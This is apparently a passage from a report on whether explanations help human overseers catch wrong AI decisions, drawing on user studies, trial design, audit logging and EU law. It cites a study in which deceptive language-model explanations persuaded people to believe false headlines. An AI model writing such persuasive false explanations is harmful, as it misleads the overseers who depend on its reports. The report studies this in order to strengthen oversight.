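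Participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, they would have done far better by accepting every answer, so their main mistake was relying on it too little. The explanations did not correct that either.

### Why people accept wrong decisions

One theory is that people treat being given an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and pay little attention to the explanation's content. This would account for why explanations increase acceptance of right and wrong decisions equally.

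Another possibility is that once people have a plausible cause, they stop looking for others. Psychologists showed something like this in a lift. Whenever the doors began to close, a man at the back moved his hands apart, and an accomplice outside pressed the button to reopen them. Most participants later said that the man had opened the doors, although they were less convinced after thinking about it. Similarly, an overseer who reads that a patient's risk is high because of her X-ray may not ask what else could have raised it.

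The effect of explanations also depends on who reads them. In two experiments on loan applications and job candidates, explanations of individual decisions increased people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. Thoughtful overseers may therefore still rely too much on the AI.

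### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much participants could earn. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer sufficiently easier to check.

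The argument can be put as a simple rule. Checking a decision is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that a check would find an error, L is the loss from letting the error through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an overseer believes that 5% of decisions are wrong and would spend an hour to avoid approving a wrong one. A reliable check is then worth up to 3 minutes of her time. She will accept the decision unchecked if checking it means rereading the whole file, which takes 10 minutes, but she will check it if an explanation directs her to a single entry she can verify in a minute.

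But the same explanation may make the AI seem more reliable. If it convinces her that only 1% of decisions are wrong, a check is worth only 36 seconds of her time, so she will not spend a minute on it. An explanation can make checking quicker and still increase overreliance. Whether it helps depends on which effect is larger, which may be why Bansal and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues got such different results.

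A maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a proposed route by following it to see whether it reaches the exit. The claims in a causal explanation vary much more in how hard they are to check.

| Claim about the smoker in the clinic | How the overseer could check it |
|---|---|
| "Her file records a positive X-ray." | Open the file and the original X-ray report |
| "Without the positive X-ray, the program would not have ordered a scan." | Change the entry in a copy of the file and run the program again |
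| "The X-ray raises her probability of cancer from 3.2% to 13%." | Repeat the calculation, and find out where the probabilities in the network came from |
| "Smoking raises the risk of cancer." | Consult medical research, because her file cannot settle it |
| "She has cancer because she smokes." | No direct check, because nobody can observe how she would have fared as a non-smoker |

An overseer with the right tools could check the first two claims, which concern the file and the program, in about a minute. The last two are about causes in the world, so she would have to take them on trust or do research that a single case rarely justifies. The argument about checking effort therefore implies that causal explanations will help overseers catch wrong entries in the file more than wrong arrows or missing causes in the causal model.

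The experiments with the reversed apps partly test the theory. People knew enough about alcohol to reject "over the limit because she drank few units" with almost no effort, but they could not judge a similar claim about a chemical. They went against the alcohol app more often than not, but did not do so with the chemical app. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if participants had ignored the explanations and relied on what they knew about drinking.

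A developer can make some checks easier. The explanation could link each fact to the original record, let the overseer rerun the decision without that fact, and cite the evidence behind each arrow in the causal model. Those citations would at least show her which causal claims rest on an experiment and which on someone's opinion.

Reading more carefully does not replace these tools. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to identify which steps in an AI's written reasoning had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, little better than chance, and nobody reached 50%. People who spent longer on a question did no better (p = 0.75), and neither background nor experience predicted scores. The texts were an AI's working rather than explanations written for an overseer, but the results show how easily readers can see connections that played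 no part in the result.

### Persuasive but false explanations

A language model can also write a convincing explanation for something false. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people made 11,780 judgements about whether news headlines were true. Some saw only an AI's true or false label for a headline, while others also read an explanation, which could be honest or deceptive.

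The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. They increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. An overseer given a wrong decision with a false explanation could therefore be less likely to catch the error than one given no explanation.

Participants found explanations less credible when their logic was invalid, which weakened the deception. The paper recommends teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would help against some false explanations, but a valid argument can start from a false premise. For example, "Smoking raises the risk of cancer, and this patient smokes, so her risk is raised" is valid even if the patient has never smoked, and a reader would have to check her file to find the error.

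The experiment concerned headlines and explanations meant to deceive, so it applies to causal models only by analogy, and most developers will not ask a language model to mislead an overseer. However, the GPT-4o explanations in Marusich and colleagues' study seem to have made wrong predictions more acceptable even though they were not meant to deceive anyone. Checking each claim against the network and the file would remove false statements about the patient or the calculation, but not a false causal claim in the network itself.

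### Asking people questions

Another approach is to turn the reasons into questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) compared this with causal explanations. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. They got either no help from the AI, causal explanations of its verdicts, or the relevant information as a question.

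People given questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. One flawed argument was that violent video games cause aggression because a player stabbed somebody after losing a game. The corresponding question was whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. According to Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you*, half of the participants found the argument logical when they saw it as a statement, and 70% spotted the fallacy when they saw the question. These figures come from a single example, so they don't establish the size of the effect.

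The gain was on flawed statements. A question can produce such a gain just by making people suspicious of everything, but then they would also reject more valid statements. To rule this out, a test has to show that people still accept valid statements as often as before.

The AI in this experiment was also always correct, so participants never had to catch a mistake, and the results don't show how questions affect people when the AI is wrong. A question may do less damage than an explanation in that case, because the reader still has to supply an answer, but a question based on a wrong verdict could direct attention to the wrong facts.

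Questions probably help by getting people to do some of the checking. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that questions increased people's desire to verify information with other sources. In the clinic, a program could display "Does the X-ray report in her file match the positive result used here?" or "Would you still want a scan if she were not short of breath?" The first question would expose the clerk's error, and the second would draw attention to the unrecorded fact.

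*Questions* (2025) sets out a taxonomy of questions for a "reflection machine", which would question decision-makers to make them think. The taxonomy draws on Socratic questioning and is meant to support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. It can help developers write questions, but it is not evidence that the questions work.

Questions also take time. In an article by Conner-Simons, Danry calls the choice between an AI that tells and an AI that asks "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". The overseers in Faas and colleagues' workshops had about 15 seconds per answer, which would be too little time for a question about each one. A program could ask questions only in borderline cases or when a missing fact could reverse the decision.

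Danry also thinks questions are better at teaching people to judge for themselves, which matters because an overseer may work with the same system for years. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied people who discussed news items with an AI over several weeks. The AI improved their judgement while they used it, but they did not get better at judging new items alone.

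By the fourth week of a study described by MIT Media Lab, participants were worse at judging news unaided after a session with the AI than they had been at the start. They judged real news about as well as before but missed more of the fake items. If the same happens to overseers, they could become steadily worse at catching wrong AI decisions. Applying a finding about news to oversight is a considerable leap, but the finding is a reason to retest overseers after they have used a system for some time.

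### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks with a fixed set of answers. It measures effects in standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores typically vary.

People who had an AI's predictions and explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with both would score higher than about 70% of people with no help. Most of this benefit came from the predictions, since people with both scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people with predictions alone, which would put the average person with both ahead of about 54% of that group.

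Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and narrowly missed significance.

In Haag's analysis, the type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show the influence of each factor, 0.07 for those that show similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The analysis has no separate category for causal explanations. It excludes studies in which people got explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn for the next one, so it provides little evidence on whether overseers could learn from explanations over many cases.

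More importantly, these averages do not separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. If explanations lead an overseer to correct four more of the AI's errors but also to override four more right decisions, accuracy does not change. In the clinic, though, correcting four wrongly refused scans would easily justify four unnecessary scans. Explanations with an average effect near zero could therefore be valuable, harmful or useless for oversight.

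The wider evidence on people working with AI is also mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should give people a chance to learn, for example from feedback. This is a fair criticism of short experiments, but participants in Marusich and colleagues' study got feedback after every case, and the explanations still did not improve their accuracy.

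### Clinicians and wrong predictions

Most of these studies tested members of the public. Professionals may be better at catching wrong AI decisions because they know more about the cases. *AI Knows Best?* cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI because they are less able to tell whether it is correct.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of expertise in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the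 clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Despite the clinicians' medical training, the biased predictions hurt their performance much more than the standard ones helped it. The explanations, which were highlighted X-rays, recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this improvement was not statistically significant.

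A written explanation such as "Her probability of pneumonia is high mainly because she is over 80" might have exposed the bias more easily than a highlighted area of lung, which does not show that the model gave weight to the patient's age. A clinician could have recognised the stated reason as questionable, but might equally have accepted it because pneumonia is common in old age.

The trials of Bayesian network explanations by Suermondt and Cooper and by Kyrimi and colleagues do not show whether explanations help people catch wrong decisions, because participants were not given any wrong advice. A trial for overseers would have to include both right and wrong decisions, with errors in the case file as well as in the causal links in the model.

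## Testing an explanation before it is used

Asking readers whether an explanation helped is the easiest way to test it and can reveal confusing sentences, but their answers are a poor guide to whether an overseer will catch a wrong decision.

### Why good ratings are not enough

Babakov and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest user study of Bayesian network explanations. They recruited 124 members of the public, taught them the basics and gave them a five-question quiz. They kept 88 participants after removing three for meaningless or AI-written answers, eight who finished in under 15 minutes and 25 who got fewer than four quiz questions right.

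Each participant saw one of two car accident cases. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. Participants read how the facts of their case changed the probability of severe damage and rated the prediction. They then read and rated an explanation built from factor arguments. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

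Babakov and colleagues conclude that the explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but they asked different questions before and after the explanation. Participants first rated whether the prediction was clear, justified and in need of explanation. Afterwards, they rated whether the reasoning was clear and whether the explanation had helped. Everyone also saw the unexplained prediction first, so some of the benefit may have come from a second look at the case. Participants did not have to spot a wrong prediction or make a decision.

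The written comments were more informative than the ratings, because they revealed a mismatch between phrases such as "weakly raises" and the displayed probabilities. The ratings were mostly high, so a developer who collected only ratings could easily have missed the problem.

In an earlier study, people's ratings did not match their understanding. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, showed 39 people why a program had refused somebody credit. One group saw a table of factors with a number for each, and the other read the same information as text.

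| | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Identified the most influential factor | 81% | 91% |
| Correct answers on which factors favoured the applicant | 90% | 64% |
| Correct answers on which factors counted against the applicant | 93% | 83% |

Readers of the text felt they understood the decision better, but they were significantly worse at identifying the factors in the applicant's favour. The other two differences in correct answers were not significant. The text group did better at recognising that the decision was not close, though the text almost stated this outright.

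The researchers deliberately chose an applicant whom the program refused but whom the original data classed as a good risk. They did not ask participants whether the refusal was wrong. Forrest and colleagues suggest that future tests ask "should this decision be challenged?", which is the question an overseer has to answer.

Readers may even be satisfied with an explanation that contains nothing useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for various people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone saw the right answers during practice. One group also read informative explanations, another read "placebic" explanations that added no information, and a third read none. All three groups then took a test without explanations.

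People who read the informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who read the empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied. Compared with no explanation, the informative explanations significantly increased the bonuses people earned for accuracy, although the reduction in average error narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar experiment and concludes that empty explanations might have scored as highly as informative ones if the experiment had relied only on a survey.

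Some people also still rate themselves as understanding an AI when unfaithful explanations barely help them predict what it will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. A highlight marked the part of each line that the AI had supposedly used, but for some groups it was partly off target. With fully accurate highlights, people made 69% of predictions correctly, and 59% of them said they understood how the AI worked. With highlights that were 70% accurate, people made only 54% of predictions correctly, when guessing would give 50%, but 40% of them still said they understood.

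People's ratings were related to their accuracy mainly when the highlights were fully accurate, so the ratings were least informative about the faulty explanations. The lines were abstract and participants had no relevant knowledge to use, so a doctor reading about a patient might notice more.

### Planting errors

In a more useful test, researchers give real overseers real cases, plant errors in some of them, and record what the overseers do. The errors should be of several kinds, because an explanation may expose one kind and hide another.

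| Where the error is | Example from the clinic | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The data | A smoker's file records a positive X-ray, but she never had one. The program orders a scan. | Cancel the scan |
| The causal graph | The arrow from pollution to cancer is missing. The program refuses a scan to a breathless non-smoker with high pollution and a positive X-ray. | Order a scan |
| The wording | The program rightly orders a scan for a smoker with a positive X-ray. The text adds that 90% of patients with this result have cancer. | Keep the scan and report the sentence |

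In the second case, suppose the program also uses breathlessness. The original network gives the patient a 17% probability of cancer, above the 10% threshold. Without the arrow, it gives 2.8%. The explanation will not mention pollution, so the overseer has to compare the text with the file to notice the omission.

The third case needs its own score because an overseer can make the right decision and still believe the false sentence. She might then tell the patient that cancer is almost certain.

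The share of wrong decisions in a test matters too. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, used a practice set in which a model did badly on half the cases. They suspect that this distorted participants' view of the model's reliability and plan to use a more realistic error rate in their full study. Overseers who expect many errors have more reason to check, so a test with many errors will probably make them look more careful than they are at work.

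Realistic rates make a trial much longer, however. Suppose overseers catch half of the planted errors without an explanation, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 384

judgements of wrong decisions in each group. If each overseer sees eight errors, that takes 48 overseers per group, and in practice more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. At an error rate of 5%, each of them would have to review 160 cases to meet eight errors. A developer who raises the rate to save time should report it alongside the results.

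### What to compare and what to score

The trial should assign overseers at random to four groups:

| What the group sees | What the comparison with the previous row shows |
|---|---|
| The decision | – |
| The decision and the probability | Whether the number helps |
| The same, with a text of equal length but no causal content | Whether having something to read changes decisions |
| The same, with the causal explanation instead of that text | What the causal content adds |

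The text without causal content could list the facts in the file and describe the clinic's procedure without saying which facts led to the decision. It should mention the same facts as the real explanation. Otherwise, the real explanation might do better only because it reminded overseers to look at the X-ray.

A third group, shown random explanations, is easy to leave out of a test but can change the conclusion. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the gain may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

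The results should give the share of errors caught separately from the share of right decisions kept, because accuracy can rise while overseers catch fewer errors, as in the example of the 100 cases. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that good AI suggestions raised people's accuracy from 31% to 56%, while poor ones lowered it from 29% to 14%. The starting figures differ because the researchers scored the unaided group separately on the questions where the AI would have been right and those where it would have been wrong. A trial of explanations needs to score every group separately on these two sets of questions.

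Reading an explanation takes time that an overseer could use in other ways. If it adds 30 seconds to each of 160 cases, the total is 80 minutes, enough to reread eight files in full at ten minutes each. A fair comparison would give the other groups the same total time and let them choose which files to examine more closely.

Finally, all the groups should judge new cases without any explanation some weeks later. Overseers who have learned how the program goes wrong will catch more errors than before, and those who have come to depend on the explanation may catch fewer. The studies by Shymanski et al. and Kruschel et al. both included a stage without help, but it came right after practice, so it can't show how long any learning lasts.

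### Calculating the most an explanation could add

A trial like this is expensive, and a calculation can sometimes show in advance that it is unlikely to find a benefit. Guo and colleagues compare the best decisions possible without looking at individual cases with the best possible using everything in the file. The difference is the most that better use of the information could achieve, so an explanation cannot add more than that.

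In the clinic example, a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a needless scan, so the total harm is the number of needless scans plus nine times the number of missed cancers. The table shows the harm for 100,000 patients, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Who gets a scan | Missed cancers | Needless scans | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,163 | 0 | 10,500 |
| Smokers with a positive X-ray | 299 | 5,808 | 8,500 |
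| Smokers with a positive X-ray who are short of breath | 601 | 1,742 | 7,200 |

Someone who knew only the average risk of 1.2% would do best to scan nobody. The last row shows the best policy for someone who knew each patient's smoking status, X-ray result and breathing. That policy misses more cancers than the one in the second row but avoids over 4,000 needless scans, which is worth it by the clinic's own weights. Using these three facts could therefore reduce harm by at most 3,300, or just under a third.

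An explanation could account for only part of that. The program in the second row already achieves 2,000 of it using only smoking and X-rays, so an overseer who approves everything gets that much without an explanation. An explanation could add at most 1,300, and only if she can find out about the patient's breathing. If she can't, no explanation could help her improve on the program, because it already makes the best possible use of the other two facts.

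To measure this remaining potential, Guo and colleagues first have people make decisions without explanations, then calculate how much an ideal reasoner who sees those decisions could still gain from the file. A later experiment measures how much of that potential people achieve when they get the explanation.

The clinic's figures assume that the files and the network are correct, so they leave out most of the errors an overseer is there to catch. A developer should therefore base the calculation on cases with known outcomes and include the planted errors. The result also depends on the harm assigned to each mistake. If the clinic scanned only patients with a probability above 30%, none of these patients would qualify, because the three facts can produce a probability of at most 24%. Knowing those facts would then have no value for this decision, however well somebody explained them.

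Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the case's facts and the program's prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The program calculates the explanation from these, so the explanation adds no information about the case. The proof assumes that the reasoner already knows how likely each outcome is for every combination of facts. No overseer knows this, so an explanation can still help a person.

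The method seems to account for a disappointing result in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiments and found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's unaided judgements. A small pilot without explanations could have revealed this before the main experiment.

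### Letting people ask questions

Some of Babakov and colleagues' participants wanted to change the facts and see how that affected the prediction. Letting people ask questions might help them more than giving them a fixed written explanation, and a few experiments have compared the two.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people understood a model that predicted whether somebody earned over $50,000. One group read a report with every available explanation. The other group chose from a list of questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and received the same explanations one at a time. Both groups predicted the model's output before seeing the explanations and again afterwards, without access to them.

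The groups started about equal, but the people who had asked questions predicted significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). They did not rate their understanding any higher, so a survey of self-rated understanding would not have shown the benefit. Those who improved most asked more questions and tended to begin with the most important attributes before exploring single ones.

This result is less secure than it looks, because Mindlin and colleagues analysed data from only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final prediction with an attribute that had no effect on the model. Some of those people may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the explanations, and the report may have confused more or fewer people than the questions did.

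Kruschel and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's errors. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions. Half could also talk to an assistant based on a language model, and the other half could consult a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants then made predictions without the assistant or the questions and answers.

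| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Located the model's errors (guessing gives 17%) | 34% | 31% |
| Understood the model (guessing gives 20%) | 50% | 47% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups were more accurate than the model, whose average error was 121. But there was no group without explanations, so their advantage may have come from common sense and the feedback during practice. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the comparison much, but with only 42 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

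The two studies are more consistent than they seem. The "dialogue" that beat the report in Mindlin and colleagues' study was a menu of fixed questions, much like what the comparison group had in Kruschel and colleagues' study. People may therefore benefit from choosing what to read and gain little more from a free conversation. A menu is also safer because a developer can check every answer in advance.

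Conversation may even make oversight worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more with a conversational explanation than with a dashboard. Both groups relied on the system too much, and a more fluent conversational version based on a language model increased the overreliance. Until someone shows that overseers catch more errors when they can ask questions, a developer should test the menu and the chat as separate versions of the explanation.

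### AI models as stand-in participants

Since trials with people are slow, a developer may want to try out explanations on AI models first. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested how well this works by adapting five published studies and having 14 models answer in place of the participants. They then scored how closely the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order).

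| Purpose of the explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | 0.76 |
| Teaching people a rule | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an AI | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model | 0.57 |
| Recommending changes after a refused loan | 0.51 |
| All five | 0.65 |

The differences between models were large. GPT-5 mini scored 0.88 overall and Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.31.

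The teaching task is the most relevant here because it included causal explanations. It was based on Warren and colleagues' experiment with the drink-driving app, in which people did best with counterfactual explanations, next best with causal ones, and worst with no explanation. Eight of the 14 models reproduced that order. But three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random guess would match one time in six. The human order is also uncertain, because not all the differences between the groups were significant. And the models learned an invented rule with unnamed variables, while people judged familiar facts about drinking.

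The stand-ins were least dependable where the groups in the human study differed little. In the task about improving a model, two Claude models came closer to reversing the human order than to matching it. In another task, sorting biographies by profession, the models did so well unaided that explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. A test with planted errors could have the same problem, because a strong model might catch a wrong entry that a hurried overseer would miss.

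Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models alongside tests on people, for example to choose which explanations to try in a pilot. A hundred responses were usually enough to show which of two explanations a model did better with, so a developer could compare a dozen drafts in an afternoon. But the method only ranks explanations and does not estimate how many errors overseers will catch. Even the best draft may leave overseers worse off than no explanation.

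## Auditing past decisions and meeting legal duties to explain

A trial can include only the errors its designers thought to plant. Once a program is in use, an auditor can look for other errors in the record of its decisions. That record should include the explanations, but there can be a faulty pattern across decisions even when each explanation is sound, as with the clinic's non-smokers.

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a 58-year-old, and the bank writes to tell him that his income was too low. This is true, since the program would have approved him if he had earned more. But if the program also counts age against applicants, older people with low incomes will get this letter more often than younger people with similar incomes, and it will not mention age.

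Detecting the difference takes many cases. If the bank approves 30% of older low-income applicants and 40% of younger low-income applicants, an auditor needs about 350 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using the same formula as for planted errors. An overseer who sees a few such files a week is unlikely to notice it.

### What to keep for an auditor

The organisation should store six things when it makes each decision.

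| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the program, including its threshold | To rerun the decision as the program made it |
| Inputs as they stood at the time | To find wrong entries, even if somebody corrected them later |
| Causal graph and its probability tables | To check the arrows behind each causal statement |
| Computed probabilities | To confirm that the rerun gives the same result |
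| Text shown to the overseer | To compare it with the calculation and see what the overseer knew |
| Overseer's action and reason | To tell the program's mistakes from the overseer's |

An audit needs the original inputs because the file may have changed since the decision. If someone at the clinic deletes the clerk's mistaken X-ray entry after the scan, the updated file will show no grounds for the program to have ordered it. The text of the explanation also needs to be stored, because a language model may write something different the next time. The overseer should record the reason for a decision on the day it is made, since a reason written months later may be a reconstruction.

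Organisations often have little evidence of what the overseer did. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many point to an organisational chart, which does not show that anyone checked anything. It recommends recording who the reviewer was, what they had authority to decide, and what should have prompted them to step in.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a longer chain, from source data through recommendation, decision and action to effects. Effects are worth recording, but the record will be one-sided. For example, a bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have.

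The law will require only some of this. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the organisations that use these systems, called deployers, must keep the logs for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to log. Six months is also short for a lender, because borrowers can take years to default. Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so they may have to remove names from older records.

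### Separating the routes from age to refusal

The law generally forbids decision-makers to hold protected traits against people. These traits include ethnic origin, sex and, in many settings, age. A causal model can separate the routes by which such a trait affects a decision. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants aged 50 or over and 1,000 younger ones. All the figures are invented.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
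|---|---|---|
| Share with a high income | 70% | 50% |
| Approved, among those with a high income | 70% | 80% |
| Approved, among those with a low income | 30% | 40% |
| Approved overall | 58% | 60% |

The causal graph has an arrow directly from age to the decision. It also has an arrow from age to income, because pay tends to rise with experience, and an arrow from income to the decision.

The direct effect compares older and younger applicants at the same income and averages the differences over the younger group's incomes:

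(70 − 80) × 0.5 + (30 − 40) × 0.5 = −10 percentage points.

The effect through income keeps the younger group's approval rates and changes only the mix of incomes:

80 × (0.7 − 0.5) + 40 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +8 percentage points.

The raw gap is 2 points, only a fifth of the direct effect, and an auditor might well dismiss it. It also doesn't show that income works in older applicants' favour. The program approves 580 older applicants. If it treated them like younger people with the same incomes, it would approve 680.

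Closing the raw gap would not solve the problem either. If the bank raised older applicants' approval rates by 2 points at each income level, the two groups would have equal approval rates overall, but an older applicant would still be 8 points less likely to get a loan than a younger one with the same income.

Pearl calls this kind of calculation mediation analysis and includes it among his seven tools. Here the two effects add up exactly to the raw gap because the age penalty is the same at both income levels, which is not usually the case. The calculation also assumes that the graph omits no common cause, such as one that affects both income and the decision.

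### How the verdict depends on the graph

The direct effect covers every influence that does not pass through a variable in the graph, so adding a variable can change it. Suppose the program reads income and loan size but never reads age. Among people with high incomes, it approves 90% of applications for small loans and 60% for large ones. Among people with low incomes, it approves 50% for small loans and 20% for large ones. At each income level, two-thirds of older applicants and one-third of younger applicants want a large loan.

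These figures produce the same approval rates as in the table, but now the whole 10-point penalty comes through loan size, and the direct effect is zero.

An auditor with the stored program and inputs can find out which account is right. She changes the age in each older applicant's file to 35, leaves everything else the same and reruns the decisions. If the program penalises age itself, about 100 more people will get loans. If it only penalises large loans, nothing will change. The test can miss a stand-in for age, such as the year someone opened their first bank account, so she should also vary any input that closely tracks age.

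Rerunning the program cannot measure the effect of age that passes through income, because that effect depends on what the older applicants would have earned if they had been younger, which the program doesn't determine. Estimating those earnings requires a causal model, and the estimate is only as accurate as that model.

Somebody also has to judge which routes are unfair. A reviewer who objects only to the direct route will find a 10-point penalty in the first version of the program, while one who counts every route will find 2 points. The bank may defend part of the direct effect by arguing that a 30-year loan to a 60-year-old would run well into retirement.

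The route through income is harder to judge for some other traits. If women earn less because employers underpay them, a bank that lends according to income passes that discrimination on. Some people would call this unfair, while others would say that a lender has to consider whether borrowers can repay. The graph cannot settle that disagreement, so an audit should report the size of the effect along each route, and the graph behind it, to let readers judge the routes for themselves.

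The auditor also needs to know who has the trait. Banks usually know their customers' ages, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows more organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment requires safeguards, such as deleting the data after use, but does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

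Explanations can also be designed to hide a discriminatory rule, so an auditor should be able to run the program as well as read its output.

### Whether overseers correct discrimination

Lawmakers partly rely on human overseers to catch discrimination, but experiments give little reason to expect overseers to do so. In an early experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the American public to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Seeing the scores led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

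These participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a later study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

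The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their decisions showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

Neither experiment set out to test causal explanations. An explanation that reported a direct effect of age or sex might have helped, because an overseer can recognise such a reason as improper in a single case. An explanation would help much less with an indirect effect through income or loan size, because each reason seems legitimate.

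The bank's auditor can measure how often overseers correct the program's age-based refusals. The auditor reruns the program with a different age to find the older applicants it refused because of their age. If there are 100 such applicants and overseers approved 15 of them anyway, oversight corrected 15% of those refusals.

Overseers can also add discrimination. Suppose a program refuses 200 older and 200 younger applicants with similar files, and overseers reverse 10 of the older group's refusals and 30 of the younger group's. The program has treated the groups alike, but the overseers have created a 10-percentage-point gap in refusal rates. The program's explanations, though accurate, would not help an auditor find the cause, so the record has to keep the program's recommendation separate from the final decision.

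### The duty to provide for oversight

EU law deals separately with the overseer, who must be able to supervise the system, and the person affected, who may be entitled to an explanation.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
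| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for people whom certain decisions affect | Applies since 2 August 2026, with doubts about its reach |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Information about automated decisions, and safeguards against them | In force since 2018 |

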